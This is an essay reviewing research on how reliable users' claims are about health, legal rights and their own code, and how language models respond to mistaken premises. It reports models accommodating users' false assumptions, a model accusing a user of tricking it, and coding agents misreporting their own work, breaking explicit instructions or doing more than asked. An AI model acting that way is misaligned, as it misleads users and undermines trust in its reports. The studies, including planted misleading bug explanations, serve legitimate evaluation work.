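In the examples above, the likelihood ratio is given. Usually the model can only roughly estimate how reliable a particular user is, and what the user says can change that estimate. For example, a stranger's claim that the Earth is flat is a reason to distrust the next thing he says.

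In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann examined how far readings from scientific instruments that may be unreliable can confirm a hypothesis. In their model, which also applies to people, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random. The hearer doesn't know which kind a source is and assigns a probability to each.

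Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a user is reliable and always affirms what is true, and a 0.4 chance that the user answers by coin toss. The user then makes a claim with a prior of 0.2. The probability that the user would make this claim is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if it is true, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false. The user is therefore four times as likely to make the claim if it is true, which raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability that the user is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.375, because a reliable user had only a 0.2 chance of making this claim and a coin-tosser had a 0.5 chance. If the claim's prior had been 0.8, the probability that the user is reliable would have risen to about 0.71.

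Both changes start from the original 0.6. A model that first marked the user down to 0.375 and then used that lower figure to weigh the claim would be counting the same thing twice, which Fricker warns against, and would end up at about 0.35 instead of 0.5.

Another philosopher, Erik Olsson, proposed a model in which reliability can range from always right to always wrong. A speaker at the lower end is anti-reliable, and the hearer should treat what they say as evidence for the opposite. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model doesn't include such speakers, since its least reliable source answers at random.

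People seem to judge claims and speakers together. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) told participants that Michael, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, had recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, hearing a claim from a reliable source such as the nurse raised belief in it by 1.84 points on average, and hearing one from an unreliable source such as the addict lowered it by 0.72. Participants therefore treated some sources as anti-reliable, as Olsson's model allows.

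Expected claims also raised the speaker's rated reliability by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. In a second sample, the rise reappeared, but the fall shrank to 0.2 points and could have been zero. In a final experiment, nobody mentioned reliability, but participants still found a neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing when the same speaker had earlier said something expected rather than unexpected. These results describe how people judge speakers and claims, and this may not be the right way to judge them.

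A claim that the hearer finds unexpected may still be true. Collins and colleagues stress that their participants didn't know the surprising claims to be false. People who distrust anyone who contradicts them will discount evidence that could correct them, and groups that do this to each other may come to disagree even more. The same could happen between a model and a well-informed user. Suppose the user in the example above was right, and the model's prior of 0.2 was too low. The user now makes a second claim, to which the model assigns a prior of 0.5. With its original estimate of the user's reliability, the model would have raised this to 0.80, but with the lowered estimate it reaches only 0.69. The model's error about the first claim has reduced how much it learns from the second. Gemini 3's accusation that Karpathy was tricking it was an extreme case of this.

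In *Formal models of source reliability* (2020), Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn tested whether revising trust in this way makes hearers more accurate. They simulated hearers who received ten reports on one hypothesis from one source, and varied the source's accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. Hearers who revised their trust after each report, under either model, ended up about as accurate as hearers who kept it fixed at roughly two thirds. Hearers who began with mild trust also couldn't discover that a source was always wrong, because its reports agreed with each other and the hearers had nothing else to compare them with.

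Knowing how often such hypotheses are true helped Olsson's hearers judge the source, but improved their final beliefs less. When the hypothesis was almost always true or almost always false, they practically ignored the reports. Merdes and colleagues also point out that revising trust one report at a time makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend as rational. Weighing all the reports together avoids this, but then the revised estimate of the speaker's reliability doesn't affect the hearer's final belief, so the hearer hasn't really used it to learn whom to trust.

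*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes this expectation-based updating from outcome-based updating, in which the hearer compares earlier reports with what turned out to be true. The distinction suggests that an assistant should be slow to lower its estimate of a user's reliability when the user says something surprising, and quicker to do so after a check shows that the user was wrong.

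### Estimating reliability from data

With enough checked answers, a company can measure how users' errors are distributed instead of assuming that they spread evenly across the wrong answers. The usual tool is a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each possible answer for each correct answer. If mistaken developers tend to blame the oldest function for a bug, the matrix will show it. When the only possible answers are true and false, the matrix contains the same information as sensitivity and specificity.

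In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) used a confusion matrix to combine a person's judgment of an image with a model's. For each possible label, they multiplied the model's probability, corrected for overconfidence, by how often people give the answer this person gave when that label is the correct one. They then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with several possible answers. In one example, a person called a blurry bear a dog, while the model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78. The combined prediction was still "bear", at 0.74, but it gave "dog" a higher probability than the model had.

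On a standard set of small photographs, people mislabelled 4.62 percent and one of the models mislabelled 6.10 percent, but combining the two reduced the error rate to 2.85 percent. On a harder set of distorted images, the error rates were 9.99, 11.1 and 6.62 percent. Combining people with the less accurate model helped in both cases because the two often failed on different images. Always trusting whichever was more accurate overall would have lost that improvement.

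The gain from combining a person's label with a model's prediction depended on how well the model's confidence was calibrated. Kerrigan and colleagues made versions of a model that gave identical answers with different degrees of confidence. When the model was overconfident, the person's label had little effect and the combination did about as badly as the model alone. When it was underconfident, the combination did little better than the person. When the researchers kept only the model's top answer and discarded its probabilities, the combination failed on the photographs and needed a large number of checked examples to work on the distorted images. A language model that sounds equally certain about everything would have the same problem using what its users know.

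Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten checked images were enough for a useful combination, even though a matrix for ten labels has 100 entries and ten images can't fill it. The method worked because it started by assuming that people are mostly right, at about the rate the model had achieved in training. That assumption is sensible for recognising animals, but in a domain where users are often wrong, overcoming it would take many more checked answers.

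Sometimes nobody has the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised a way to estimate people's error rates without them, provided that several people have answered the same questions. As Kerrigan and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the true answers and the error rates together. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority view, and works out how often each person departs from it. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the people who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Kerrigan and colleagues adapted this method to combine a person's answers with a model's. The combination again outperformed either alone, although it needed more human labels than the version with checked answers.

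This approach is attractive for a company with millions of conversations and few verified facts, but it is very vulnerable to shared mistakes. If most tenants believe in the winter rule and the model gives it some credence, the method will count the rule as real, rate the believers as reliable and mark down the few tenants who know the law.

Images are also an easier case than conversation. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to answering questions in text. Their participants chose from a fixed list of labels for pictures the researchers gave them, while users of an assistant decide what to bring up and how to phrase it. The matrix also described the crowd as a whole, because the researchers picked one person's label at random for each image. Such a matrix could show how often patients confuse one infection with another, but not whether a particular patient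 is the nurse who has seen the lab result.

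## How often people are right about their health and their legal rights

Few researchers have checked how often patients are right about what is wrong with them. McLellan and colleagues, at Oxford, looked for studies that compared adults' self-diagnoses with those of a clinician or laboratory, across the conditions that family doctors treat most often. They found 18 suitable studies among 5,047 records, and these covered only vaginal infections (five studies), skin conditions (four) and HIV (nine).

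Even these 18 studies are a poor guide to what people type into a chatbot, because participants in 16 of them used some kind of test. All nine HIV studies, with 13,103 participants, used a kit that tests fluid from the mouth. The high accuracy for HIV is therefore the accuracy of a kit and a person reading it, and doesn't show that people can recognise HIV from their symptoms. The kits did slightly worse in the four studies that checked them more strictly, against laboratory tests, where they caught 87.7 percent of infections, compared with 92.8 percent across all nine.

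The poor figures for yeast infection, or *Candida* vaginitis, come from a single study of a kit for women in the military, which caught only 18 percent of cases. The kit combined a measure of acidity, a test for certain chemicals and the symptom of itching. The accuracy of kits like this depends a lot on the cut-off the manufacturer chooses. In another study, women tested themselves for a different infection, bacterial vaginosis, with a paper strip that measures acidity. When a pH of 4.7 or more counted as positive, the strips caught 45 percent of infections and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the women without one. With a cut-off of 4.5, they caught 95 percent and wrongly flagged 59 percent. A user who correctly reads a strip as positive may therefore not have the infection.

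The two eczema studies come closest to unaided self-diagnosis. Their 710 participants answered a questionnaire about signs and symptoms and judged whether they had eczema. Between 70 and 87 percent of those with eczema correctly said they had it, and between 79 and 100 percent of those without it correctly said they didn't. But one study recruited hairdressers, who may see a lot of eczema at work, and the other recruited patients at a dermatology clinic, 113 of whom had been diagnosed with eczema in the past year. People noticing a rash for the first time would probably do worse. McLellan and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support routine self-diagnosis for any of the three groups of conditions.

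### Two infections, two error rates

*OTC Antifungal Drug Misuse Associated With Patient-Diagnosed Vulvovaginal Candidiasis* summarises a 2002 study by Ferris and colleagues of women in five urban areas who were buying an over-the-counter antifungal for symptoms they had diagnosed themselves. The researchers examined 95 of the women and ran laboratory tests. Only 33.7 percent had a yeast infection and nothing else. Another 21.1 percent had a mixed infection, 18.9 percent had bacterial vaginosis, which antifungals don't treat, and 13.7 percent had nothing that the tests could detect. The rest had other conditions.

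Every woman in the study had in effect claimed to have a yeast infection, so the share who were right is a domain base rate. It is about a third if the claim means a yeast infection alone, and about 55 percent if mixed infections count. Walling, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, counted mixed infections and warned that only half of such women would get appropriate treatment from the products they bought. One of the diagnoses was acute salpingitis, an infection of the fallopian tubes that needs hospital care.

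Women who had already had a yeast infection diagnosed by a clinician were no more accurate than the others, and neither were women who had read the label on the packet. So the obvious question, "Have you had this before?", would not have helped a model decide which women to believe here.

In one study, women with recurrent urinary infections were usually right when they thought they had another. *Patient-Initiated Treatment of Uncomplicated Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Young Women* (Gupta, Hooton and colleagues, 2001) reports on 172 women at a university clinic who had each had at least two such infections in the past year. They took home a urine cup and a short course of antibiotics, and if they thought they had another infection, they collected a sample and then started treatment. Over the following months, 88 of them did this a total of 172 times (the match with the number of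 women is a coincidence). Laboratory cultures confirmed an infection in 84 percent of these episodes, and one woman turned out to have chlamydia. The women were right 94 percent of the time if probable infections are included, meaning those where the urine contained white blood cells but no bacteria and the researchers found no other cause.

It is not obvious why Gupta's participants did so much better than Ferris's, many of whom had also had their condition before. Urinary infections may feel more distinctive. Gupta's participants had also had several recent episodes, and the researchers told them to compare their symptoms with those. And a woman who gets two or more urinary infections a year and has the symptoms again probably has another one, whether or not she is a good judge. The women's medical histories may therefore explain much of the 94 percent, and a model could consider those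 histories without deferring to the women's diagnoses.

There is some evidence that the women used judgment, though. In follow-up interviews, 64 of the women mentioned mild symptoms that they had decided were not an infection, and all of these went away without treatment. Some could have been slight infections that cleared by themselves, but the women were clearly not taking antibiotics for every mild symptom. The result may not extend far beyond the people in the study, who were mostly students and had an average age of 23. Gupta and colleagues excluded women with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease or a recent pregnancy.

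### Repeating what a doctor said

A patient who says "I have diabetes" is usually repeating what a doctor told her, so to be right she only has to have understood and remembered it. Repeating a diagnosis is a different type of claim from reaching one. Researchers have studied the first type far more than the second, by comparing patients' reports with their medical records.

They usually give the result as Cohen's kappa, because simple agreement is misleading when a condition is rare. If two people filled in forms at random, and each ticked "depression" for about one patient in ten, their forms would still agree most of the time, since nearly all the boxes would be empty. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two sources achieve:

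kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Sridharan, Berdeprado and colleagues (2014), in *A self-report comorbidity questionnaire for haemodialysis patients*, asked 282 people on dialysis to tick their conditions on a list and compared their answers with hospital records. For depression, patients and records agreed in 88 percent of cases. The records listed depression for 6.0 percent of patients and 12.4 percent reported it themselves, so chance alone would produce agreement in about 83 percent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For depression, kappa was (0.88 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83), or 0.29, and for arthritis it was 0.35. For diabetes, patients and records agreed in 99 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent expected by chance, and kappa was 0.97.

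A low kappa doesn't show whether the patients or the records were wrong. Seventy-two patients said they had arthritis, but the hospital had recorded it for only 22. The overall agreement of 81 percent implies that about 20 people were in both groups. The patients therefore reported nearly every case in the hospital's records, along with about 50 that weren't there. Sridharan and colleagues point out that family doctors usually diagnose and treat arthritis, and that it may never reach a hospital file. Many of those 50 patients may well have been right.

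The patients also seem to have known things the records lacked. Over the next 18 months, 58 of the 282 died. A score based on the patients' answers predicted these deaths about as well as a standard score based on the records, and the two together predicted them better than either alone. The patients' score also counted whether each condition was being treated and whether it limited their activities, so the improvement from combining the scores doesn't come only from extra diagnoses. Still, a model that treated the hospital file as the truth and dismissed anything patients added would have lost useful information.

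*Emergency department visits due to severe falls* (Fellhölter, Stuckenschneider and colleagues, 2025) compared the diagnoses reported by 216 Germans over 60 with their family doctors' records. Agreement was good for cancer (0.76) and diabetes (0.68) but poor for depression (0.17) and arthrosis, or wear of the joints (0.13). The two low figures are similar to those from the dialysis unit, but here patients were leaving diagnoses out. Doctors had recorded arthrosis for 91 people, at most 39 of whom reported it, and depression for 31, while only seven people reported it.

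The way the questions were asked may explain part of this. The dialysis patients ticked conditions on a list, whereas Fellhölter and colleagues asked people to name all their existing conditions, and people forget some or don't think them worth mentioning. A chatbot that asks "do you have any other medical conditions?" uses the second method. If the answer matters for a drug interaction, the chatbot would do better to ask about the relevant conditions by name.

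*A comparison between the self-report of chronic cardiovascular diseases* (Zeynalova, Worringen and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, checked answers from 1,784 residents of Leipzig against their health insurers' records of their diagnoses. It reports the two kinds of error separately.

| Condition | People reporting it whose insurer had a record of it | People with an insurer's record who reported it |
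|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 87% | 58% |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 78% | 65% |
| Heart attack | 76% | 61% |
| Heart failure | 56% | 20% |

A person who reports a stroke has very likely had one, at least if the insurers' records are right. But not mentioning heart failure is only weak evidence that a person doesn't have it. Of the 171 people whose insurers had recorded heart failure, 136 did not report it. If someone says they don't have the condition, the probability that they do would fall only from 9.6 percent to about 8 percent. Zeynalova and colleagues treated the insurers' data as the most reliable source available, but it can contain mistakes, and some of the unconfirmed reports may be correct.

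A single reliability figure for "medicine" would be useless because accuracy varies so much between conditions. People are right about a yeast infection between a third and a half of the time, and about a recurrent urinary infection more than four times in five. Even when people are only repeating a diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, their reports of a stroke are much more reliable than their reports of heart failure. None of these studies measured the plainest claims, such as "it itches" or "it started on Tuesday", which are the ones doctors most need from their patients.

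### What workers think the law is

Legal beliefs are in one way easier to check than medical ones, because a researcher can describe a situation, ask people whether it is legal and compare their answers with the law. Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, did this with the American rule of employment at will. The rule lets an employer fire someone for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law, such as the ban on racial discrimination, forbids it.

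In 1996, Kim surveyed people waiting to file claims at the six unemployment offices in and around St. Louis, Missouri. Of the 398 people approached, 337 agreed to take part. They read descriptions of eight firings, including the employer's reason for each, and said whether a court would find each firing lawful. Kim instructed them not to answer based on the result they wanted.

Respondents got 51 percent of the answers right on average, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin, and they erred mostly by thinking that lawful firings were unlawful. They were wrong 60.7 percent of the time when the firing was lawful, compared with 9.6 percent when it was unlawful. Large majorities wrongly believed that Missouri law forbids an employer to fire someone out of personal dislike (89 percent), because of a mistaken belief that the person stole money (87 percent), or to hire a cheaper replacement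 (82 percent).

Two of the eight firings had ordinary business reasons, poor performance and lack of work, and most people knew that these were lawful. On the other six, 63 percent of participants got exactly two right. Two of those six firings were illegal, so someone who believed that the law forbids firing anyone without a good reason would get the same score. Most participants, then, were applying a single clear rule quite consistently, but that rule was not Missouri law.

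How far to trust such a person depends heavily on whether they say a firing was lawful or unlawful. Across all eight questions, participants who called a firing unlawful were right about 33 percent of the time, and those who called one lawful were right about 92 percent of the time. These rates depend on Kim's mix of questions, in which six of the eight firings were lawful. Participants' poor ability to tell the cases apart does not depend on that mix. When a firing lacked a good business reason, they called it unlawful 88 percent of the time if it was unlawful and 84 percent of the time if it was lawful. Their opinion that such a firing was illegal was therefore almost no evidence that it was, with a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

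Written evidence did little to change respondents' minds. In a later question, a company had reserved the right in its personnel manual to discharge employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Nearly 63 percent still thought that the company could not legally fire a worker to save on wages. Among those who had already called that sort of firing illegal, 74 percent kept their answer. A worker who pastes such a clause into a chat may misstate its effect, so a model should give the worker's reading much less weight than the clause itself.

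All the participants were unemployed, and most had recently lost a job. The sample may have underrepresented better educated and better paid people, who did somewhat better. The survey is also thirty years old. But Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, repeated the St. Louis survey in New York and California and found that workers there overestimated their rights in very similar ways.

The law varied more across these states. When Kim wrote, courts in California readily enforced an employer's general promises of job security, while courts in Missouri refused to treat a personnel manual as a contract. Montana had abandoned the at-will rule. A worker in Missouri and a worker in Montana might therefore tell a model the same thing about unfair dismissal, with the same confidence and for the same reasons, and only the Montana worker would be right. Knowing which state they live in would help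 the model more than knowing anything about their education or experience.

### Marriage, and what looks like marriage

The best-known legal mistake in England and Wales is to believe in "common-law marriage", the idea that couples who live together for long enough acquire the rights of a married couple. In a national survey published in January 2019, 46 percent of people believed this and only 41 percent gave the right answer, according to the University of Exeter's *46% of us are under the wrong impression*. The share who believed it had barely changed from 47 percent in 2005, although the government had begun paying for a campaign to correct the mistake in 2004.

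Being personally affected by a law is evidently a poor sign of knowing it. Forty-eight percent of cohabiting people believed the myth, compared with 39 percent of single people. Belief was highest, at 55 percent, in households with children, which often have the most to lose when a couple separates.

Pleasence and Balmer (2012), in *Ignorance in Bliss*, asked about specific rights instead. They surveyed 3,453 people, who heard a story about John, who earns a good salary, and Sarah, who looks after the home. The researchers randomly varied whether the couple were married or only living together, and for how long, from one month to 20 years. Participants then said what rights John or Sarah would have if the couple separated, if John died without a will, and if the couple had a baby who needed urgent medical treatment.

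| Right | Married couple: answered yes (correct) | Unmarried couple: answered yes (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah can claim financial support if they separate after ten years | 65% | 52% |
| Sarah automatically inherits some of John's property | 43% | 14% |
| John can decide on the child's treatment alone | 52% | 47% |

If everyone knew the law, the first column would be 100 percent and the second zero. John had no automatic right to decide when unmarried because, in the story, his name was missing from the birth certificate. People overestimated the rights of unmarried couples, as the myth would suggest, but they also underestimated the rights of married ones. For support and medical decisions, they gave nearly the same answers for married and unmarried couples, although the law treats the two situations as opposites.

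The share of people who thought that an unmarried Sarah had a good claim to support also rose steadily with the length of the relationship. It was only 11 percent after one month, and the curve that Pleasence and Balmer fitted to the answers reaches 50 percent at ten years and two months. English law sets no length of time after which an unmarried partner gains such a claim. People seem to feel that a long relationship creates obligations, and to assume that the law imposes them.

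The two surveys also show how much an error rate depends on wording. Nearly half of people accept the general claim that couples living together have a common-law marriage, but only 14 percent thought that Sarah would automatically inherit anything from a man she hadn't married. The comparison is rough because the surveys were done in different years. Still, a user who calls herself somebody's "common-law wife" may have quite accurate ideas about some of her rights, so a model should check the particular right she is relying on before concluding that she has the law wrong.

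### Why legal mistakes lean the same way

Kim, like Pleasence and Balmer, favours the explanation that people who don't know the law assume it matches their sense of what is fair. Firing a person over a theft she can prove she didn't commit seems outrageous to them, so they assume it is illegal. They think a woman who kept house for a man for ten years ought not to leave with nothing, so they assume she has a claim. Pleasence and Balmer point to an earlier survey in which 87 percent of people thought that an unmarried partner who had worked unpaid in the other's business for ten years should get something on separation, and 93 percent thought so if the couple were married. The difference between married and unmarried couples is about the same size in people's opinions about what the law should be as in their beliefs about what it is.

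The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming. In the same earlier survey, 55 percent of people who favoured equal rights for cohabitants believed in common-law marriage, but so did 44 percent of those who didn't, so a sense of fairness doesn't fully explain the belief. The phrase itself probably contributes. Newspapers began using it regularly and without disapproval only in the 1970s, and as late as 2012 a British price-comparison site still offered "common law" as a marital status on its forms, which gave people who selected it some reason to think it had legal meaning.

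Whatever its source, this kind of error does not average out, because many people share it, as they did the tenants' winter rule. A majority vote among all 337 participants in St. Louis would have been right about four of the eight firings, no better than the average individual. The vote on firing for personal dislike would have been wrong by more than ten to one.

Experience doesn't reliably correct such beliefs either. Pleasence and Balmer cite a study of cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, who believed that when a car hits a cow on open range, "the motorist buys the cow". They kept believing this even though insurance companies and courts repeatedly followed other principles. People also judge their own legal knowledge poorly. Advicenow's *When legal rights are not a reality* describes research by Denvir, Balmer and Pleasence, which found that people overestimate some of their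 entitlements and underestimate others, and that asking people whether they know their rights is a problematic way to measure their knowledge. A model would therefore learn little from asking a tenant whether he is sure of his rights.

People tend to assume the law matches what seems fair, and a mistake with a predictable direction is easier to allow for than a random one. A model can treat a legal claim with more caution when it matches what most people would consider fair, especially if the user gives no source, and with less caution when it doesn't. An employee in Missouri who says "they can fire me for no reason at all" is stating something unwelcome that most people around her disbelieve, and she has probably looked it up or learned it from bad experience. But this is only a guide to which claims are most worth checking. Many fair-sounding rules really are law, including the two in Kim's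 survey that protect workers who report fire hazards or refuse to take part in illegal billing.

### What models do with a mistaken question

Users often build their mistakes into questions, as the patient may have done when she asked about creams. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such questions, using real ones from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. They used GPT-5 to search about 33,000 exchanges for those in which the clinician had answered a different question from the one asked, because the original rested on a false or dangerous assumption. This left 1,103, about 3 percent of the total. That figure roughly measures how often a mistake was serious enough that the doctor would not answer the question as asked. It isn't an error rate for patients, because a busy doctor may let a harmless mistake pass.

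In an example the researchers made up in the style of the real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. It is now red, and she asks how to remove the splinter she thinks is stuck in it. An inflamed toe can be an emergency for someone with diabetes, so a doctor would tell her to have it examined in person instead of explaining how to remove a splinter.

Sambara and colleagues gave 100 of the real questions to five models. They scored each answer on whether it addressed at least one of the false assumptions, and separately on whether it accommodated them by providing the help the patient had asked for. Doctors on the team defined what counted as accommodation for each question. In a case like the splinter, any description of how to remove it would count.

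| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

The two columns add up to well over 100 percent for every model, so many answers must have done both. For GPT-5, at least 61 of the 100 answers corrected the patient and then helped her proceed as if she were right. Doctors read ten of the answers in which GPT-5 raised the problem and found that in three of them the correction took up 5 percent of the text or less. A worried reader could easily miss it among the instructions.

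Much of the problem was that the models failed to recognise the mistakes, but they also accommodated some that had been pointed out to them. When the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, the share of answers that accommodated them fell from 74 to 39 percent for Llama and from 60 to 33 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best result in the study. GPT-5 improved less. Given the list, it addressed a false assumption every time but still accommodated the mistake in 60 percent of its answers. Telling the models to look for false assumptions before answering helped some of the smaller ones but hardly changed GPT-5's rate, which went from 73 to 72 percent. Supplying passages from medical texts made all five models less likely to accommodate the mistake, but also less likely to point it out.

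Sambara and colleagues suspect that training is to blame, because developers reward models for answering the question, and the person judging the answer is often the one who asked. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Their standard is also strict. A model would fail if it told the woman with diabetes to go to hospital at once and then explained what to do if she couldn't get there for two days, and not every doctor would agree with that judgment.

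A more serious limitation is that every question in the test contains a mistake, so a model that challenged everything its users said would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend using their test alongside others that contain sound questions. The error rates for the two infections show why both kinds of question are needed. A model that questioned every self-diagnosis would often help women who think they have a yeast infection, but it would waste the time of nearly all of Gupta's participants, who were right and needed antibiotics.

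The method for finding these questions could work equally well on a forum where lawyers answer the public, because legal questions contain hidden mistakes in the same way. Suppose a woman in England asks how to claim her half of the house as her partner's common-law wife. A model could explain that common-law marriage doesn't exist there and still describe how to claim half, repeating the mistake in the splinter example. Her claim depends on ordinary property law, so a lawyer would probably drop the question about half and ask two things she is likely to know: whose name the house is in and what she has paid towards it.

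## How often developers are right about their own code

A model can often read the code a developer is talking about, whereas it can't examine a patient's rash. Coding agents, which are models that can open and edit a project's files and run commands, can search for every place that calls a function, so they can check part of the developer's claim about nulls. If she means that no other code in the project passes her function a null, the agent can check that in the files. But it probably has only her word if she means that her client's data never leaves that field blank.

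The common assumption that developers can be trusted about their own codebase is reasonable for matters such as why the team chose a design or what the client wants, because nobody else in the conversation knows. It is less safe for claims about what a function does or where a bug is, since a developer may not have written the code or may have forgotten it.

### What only the developer knows

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments that three agents (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) left on developers' proposed changes to 341 Python projects. Developers marked about 71 percent of the comments as resolved. To find out why the rest stayed open, the researchers read 470 discussions in which the developer who proposed the change had replied, and grouped the replies by the reason given. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion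 but not closed the thread. The table sorts the main reasons for disagreeing by what could settle each disagreement, a distinction the study doesn't draw.

| What the developer replied | Replies | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The code fits constraints the agent can't see | 64 | Mostly the developer's word |
| The behaviour is intended | 37 | Mostly the developer's word |
| We prefer it this way | 11 | The developer's word |
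| The agent is factually wrong | 67 | The code |
| The code already handles this | 12 | The code |
| I disagree, or I doubt it | 39 | Depends on the dispute |

The first three rows fall under what Cynthia and colleagues call "intentional design decision", the most common reason for rejection. One agent recommended a different way of recording a program's activity, and the developer explained that the records were meant to go somewhere else. Another agent flagged an alert that was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was intended. An agent could read every file and still miss these intentions if nobody had written them down.

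Core developers, the most active fifth in each project, gave this kind of reason in 29 percent of their replies, and other developers in 17 percent. Core developers wrote 72 percent of the 112 replies, but the paper's summary mistakenly gives that figure as the share of comments they rejected on this ground. Core developers may know more about why the code is the way it is. They may also just feel freer to say no.

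Cynthia and colleagues took the categories from what developers wrote, and they describe no check of whether the developer or the agent was right. A developer who had overlooked a flaw could still call it intentional, and a newcomer may be guessing at why a predecessor did something odd. Most refusals also came without an explanation, since only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. The study therefore shows that developers often appeal to knowledge the agent lacks, but not how often that knowledge is accurate.

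### What the files can settle

When a developer says that the agent has misread the code, the agent can usually verify this by looking at the code. In one discussion, an agent warned about a possible problem with some input, and the developer replied that the check for it was four lines above.

The cause of a bug is harder to establish, and people who report bugs often volunteer a theory. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for how agents handle misleading situations, includes an example. A user noticed that a function for scoring predictions averaged over every category, even when asked to use only some of them. The user reported that this happened whenever the requested list included category 0, but the function was ignoring the list altogether. The agent believed the user and wrote a special rule for category 0, which left the real fault in place. The user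 was right that the average was wrong but mistaken about when and why.

People can be wrong even about whether something is a bug. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller manually examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8 percent had led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature, a change to the documentation or a reorganisation of the code. That gives a domain base rate of about two thirds for the claim "this is a bug". The rate isn't specific to developers, since users file reports too, and the line between a bug and a missing feature is partly a matter of opinion. It also doesn't measure how often people who have found a real bug are right about its cause.

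### How often developers object, and to what

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from developers who agreed to make them public. It found that users of one agent, Claude Code, pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns, or 50.2 percent if interruptions are included.

Pushback covers much more than disputes of fact, so this doesn't show that the agent is wrong half the time. Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, and a "correction" can be a change of mind, such as deciding to skip the tests. They used a language model to label the messages, and on a sample of 100, it agreed with human annotators 79 percent of the time about whether a message was pushback.

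*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. A language model searched for episodes where a developer's objection revealed a problem. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes because the log didn't support them, leaving 16,118. An episode could have more than one label.

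| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| It ran a faulty command | 3% |

The two most common complaints are about what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer is the authority on both. A minority of complaints are about how the code works. In one typical misdiagnosis, the agent blamed cached files for a build failure that came from a single source file. In 41 percent of misdiagnoses, the agent had acted before gathering enough information about the project.

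The count depends heavily on how an objection is defined. In command-line sessions, which include all those with Claude Code, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns, while Baumann and colleagues counted pushback in about 46. An episode in Tang's study can span several messages, and the study kept only cases with clear evidence in the log.

Neither count shows who was right. A developer who wrongly insists that a fix failed is counted the same as one who caught a real failure. Tang and colleagues had two experts review 200 episodes, and 93 percent passed, but the experts judged whether the conversation contained a genuine breakdown and did not test the disputed claims against the code. Developers also correct many of the agents' mistakes themselves without mentioning them, so the logs miss those errors. A company that treated every correction as true when training its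 next model would teach the model some of its users' mistakes.

Developers' reports of failure probably deserve more trust than their other claims about their code. A developer who says "it still crashes" has usually just watched the program crash. She could be running an old version by accident, but there are fewer ways to be wrong about a crash than about its cause.

### What agents do with a wrong diagnosis

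Experiments can include user claims that are known to be false, which the logs lack. Zhang and colleagues took real bug reports from open-source projects and kept only bugs that at least three of five earlier models had fixed. A language model that had seen the correct fix then wrote a professional-sounding explanation that blamed something else, and the researchers added it to the report. They ran an agent until it had gathered the relevant evidence, froze the session and asked each model for its next step.

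The language model that had written the false explanations also judged whether each response accepted them. The eleven models with complete results on this part of the benchmark fully accepted the false explanation in 20 to 49 percent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and a small Qwen model and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted the explanation in 5 percent of cases, but its results are incomplete because some sessions were too long for it.

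In one case, the agent had already seen code showing that a function could handle a certain type of data, but it still repeated the user's planted claim that this type was the problem and added a redundant fix. In one of the better responses, the model inspected the code that the user blamed, found nothing there that could cause the fault, and went on to check how the object was first created.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The planted explanations may also have been more persuasive than most real mistakes, since their author knew the right answer and was steering away from it. As with the medical questions that Sambara and colleagues collected, every case contained a mistake, so the test can't measure how much an agent loses by ignoring correct diagnoses.

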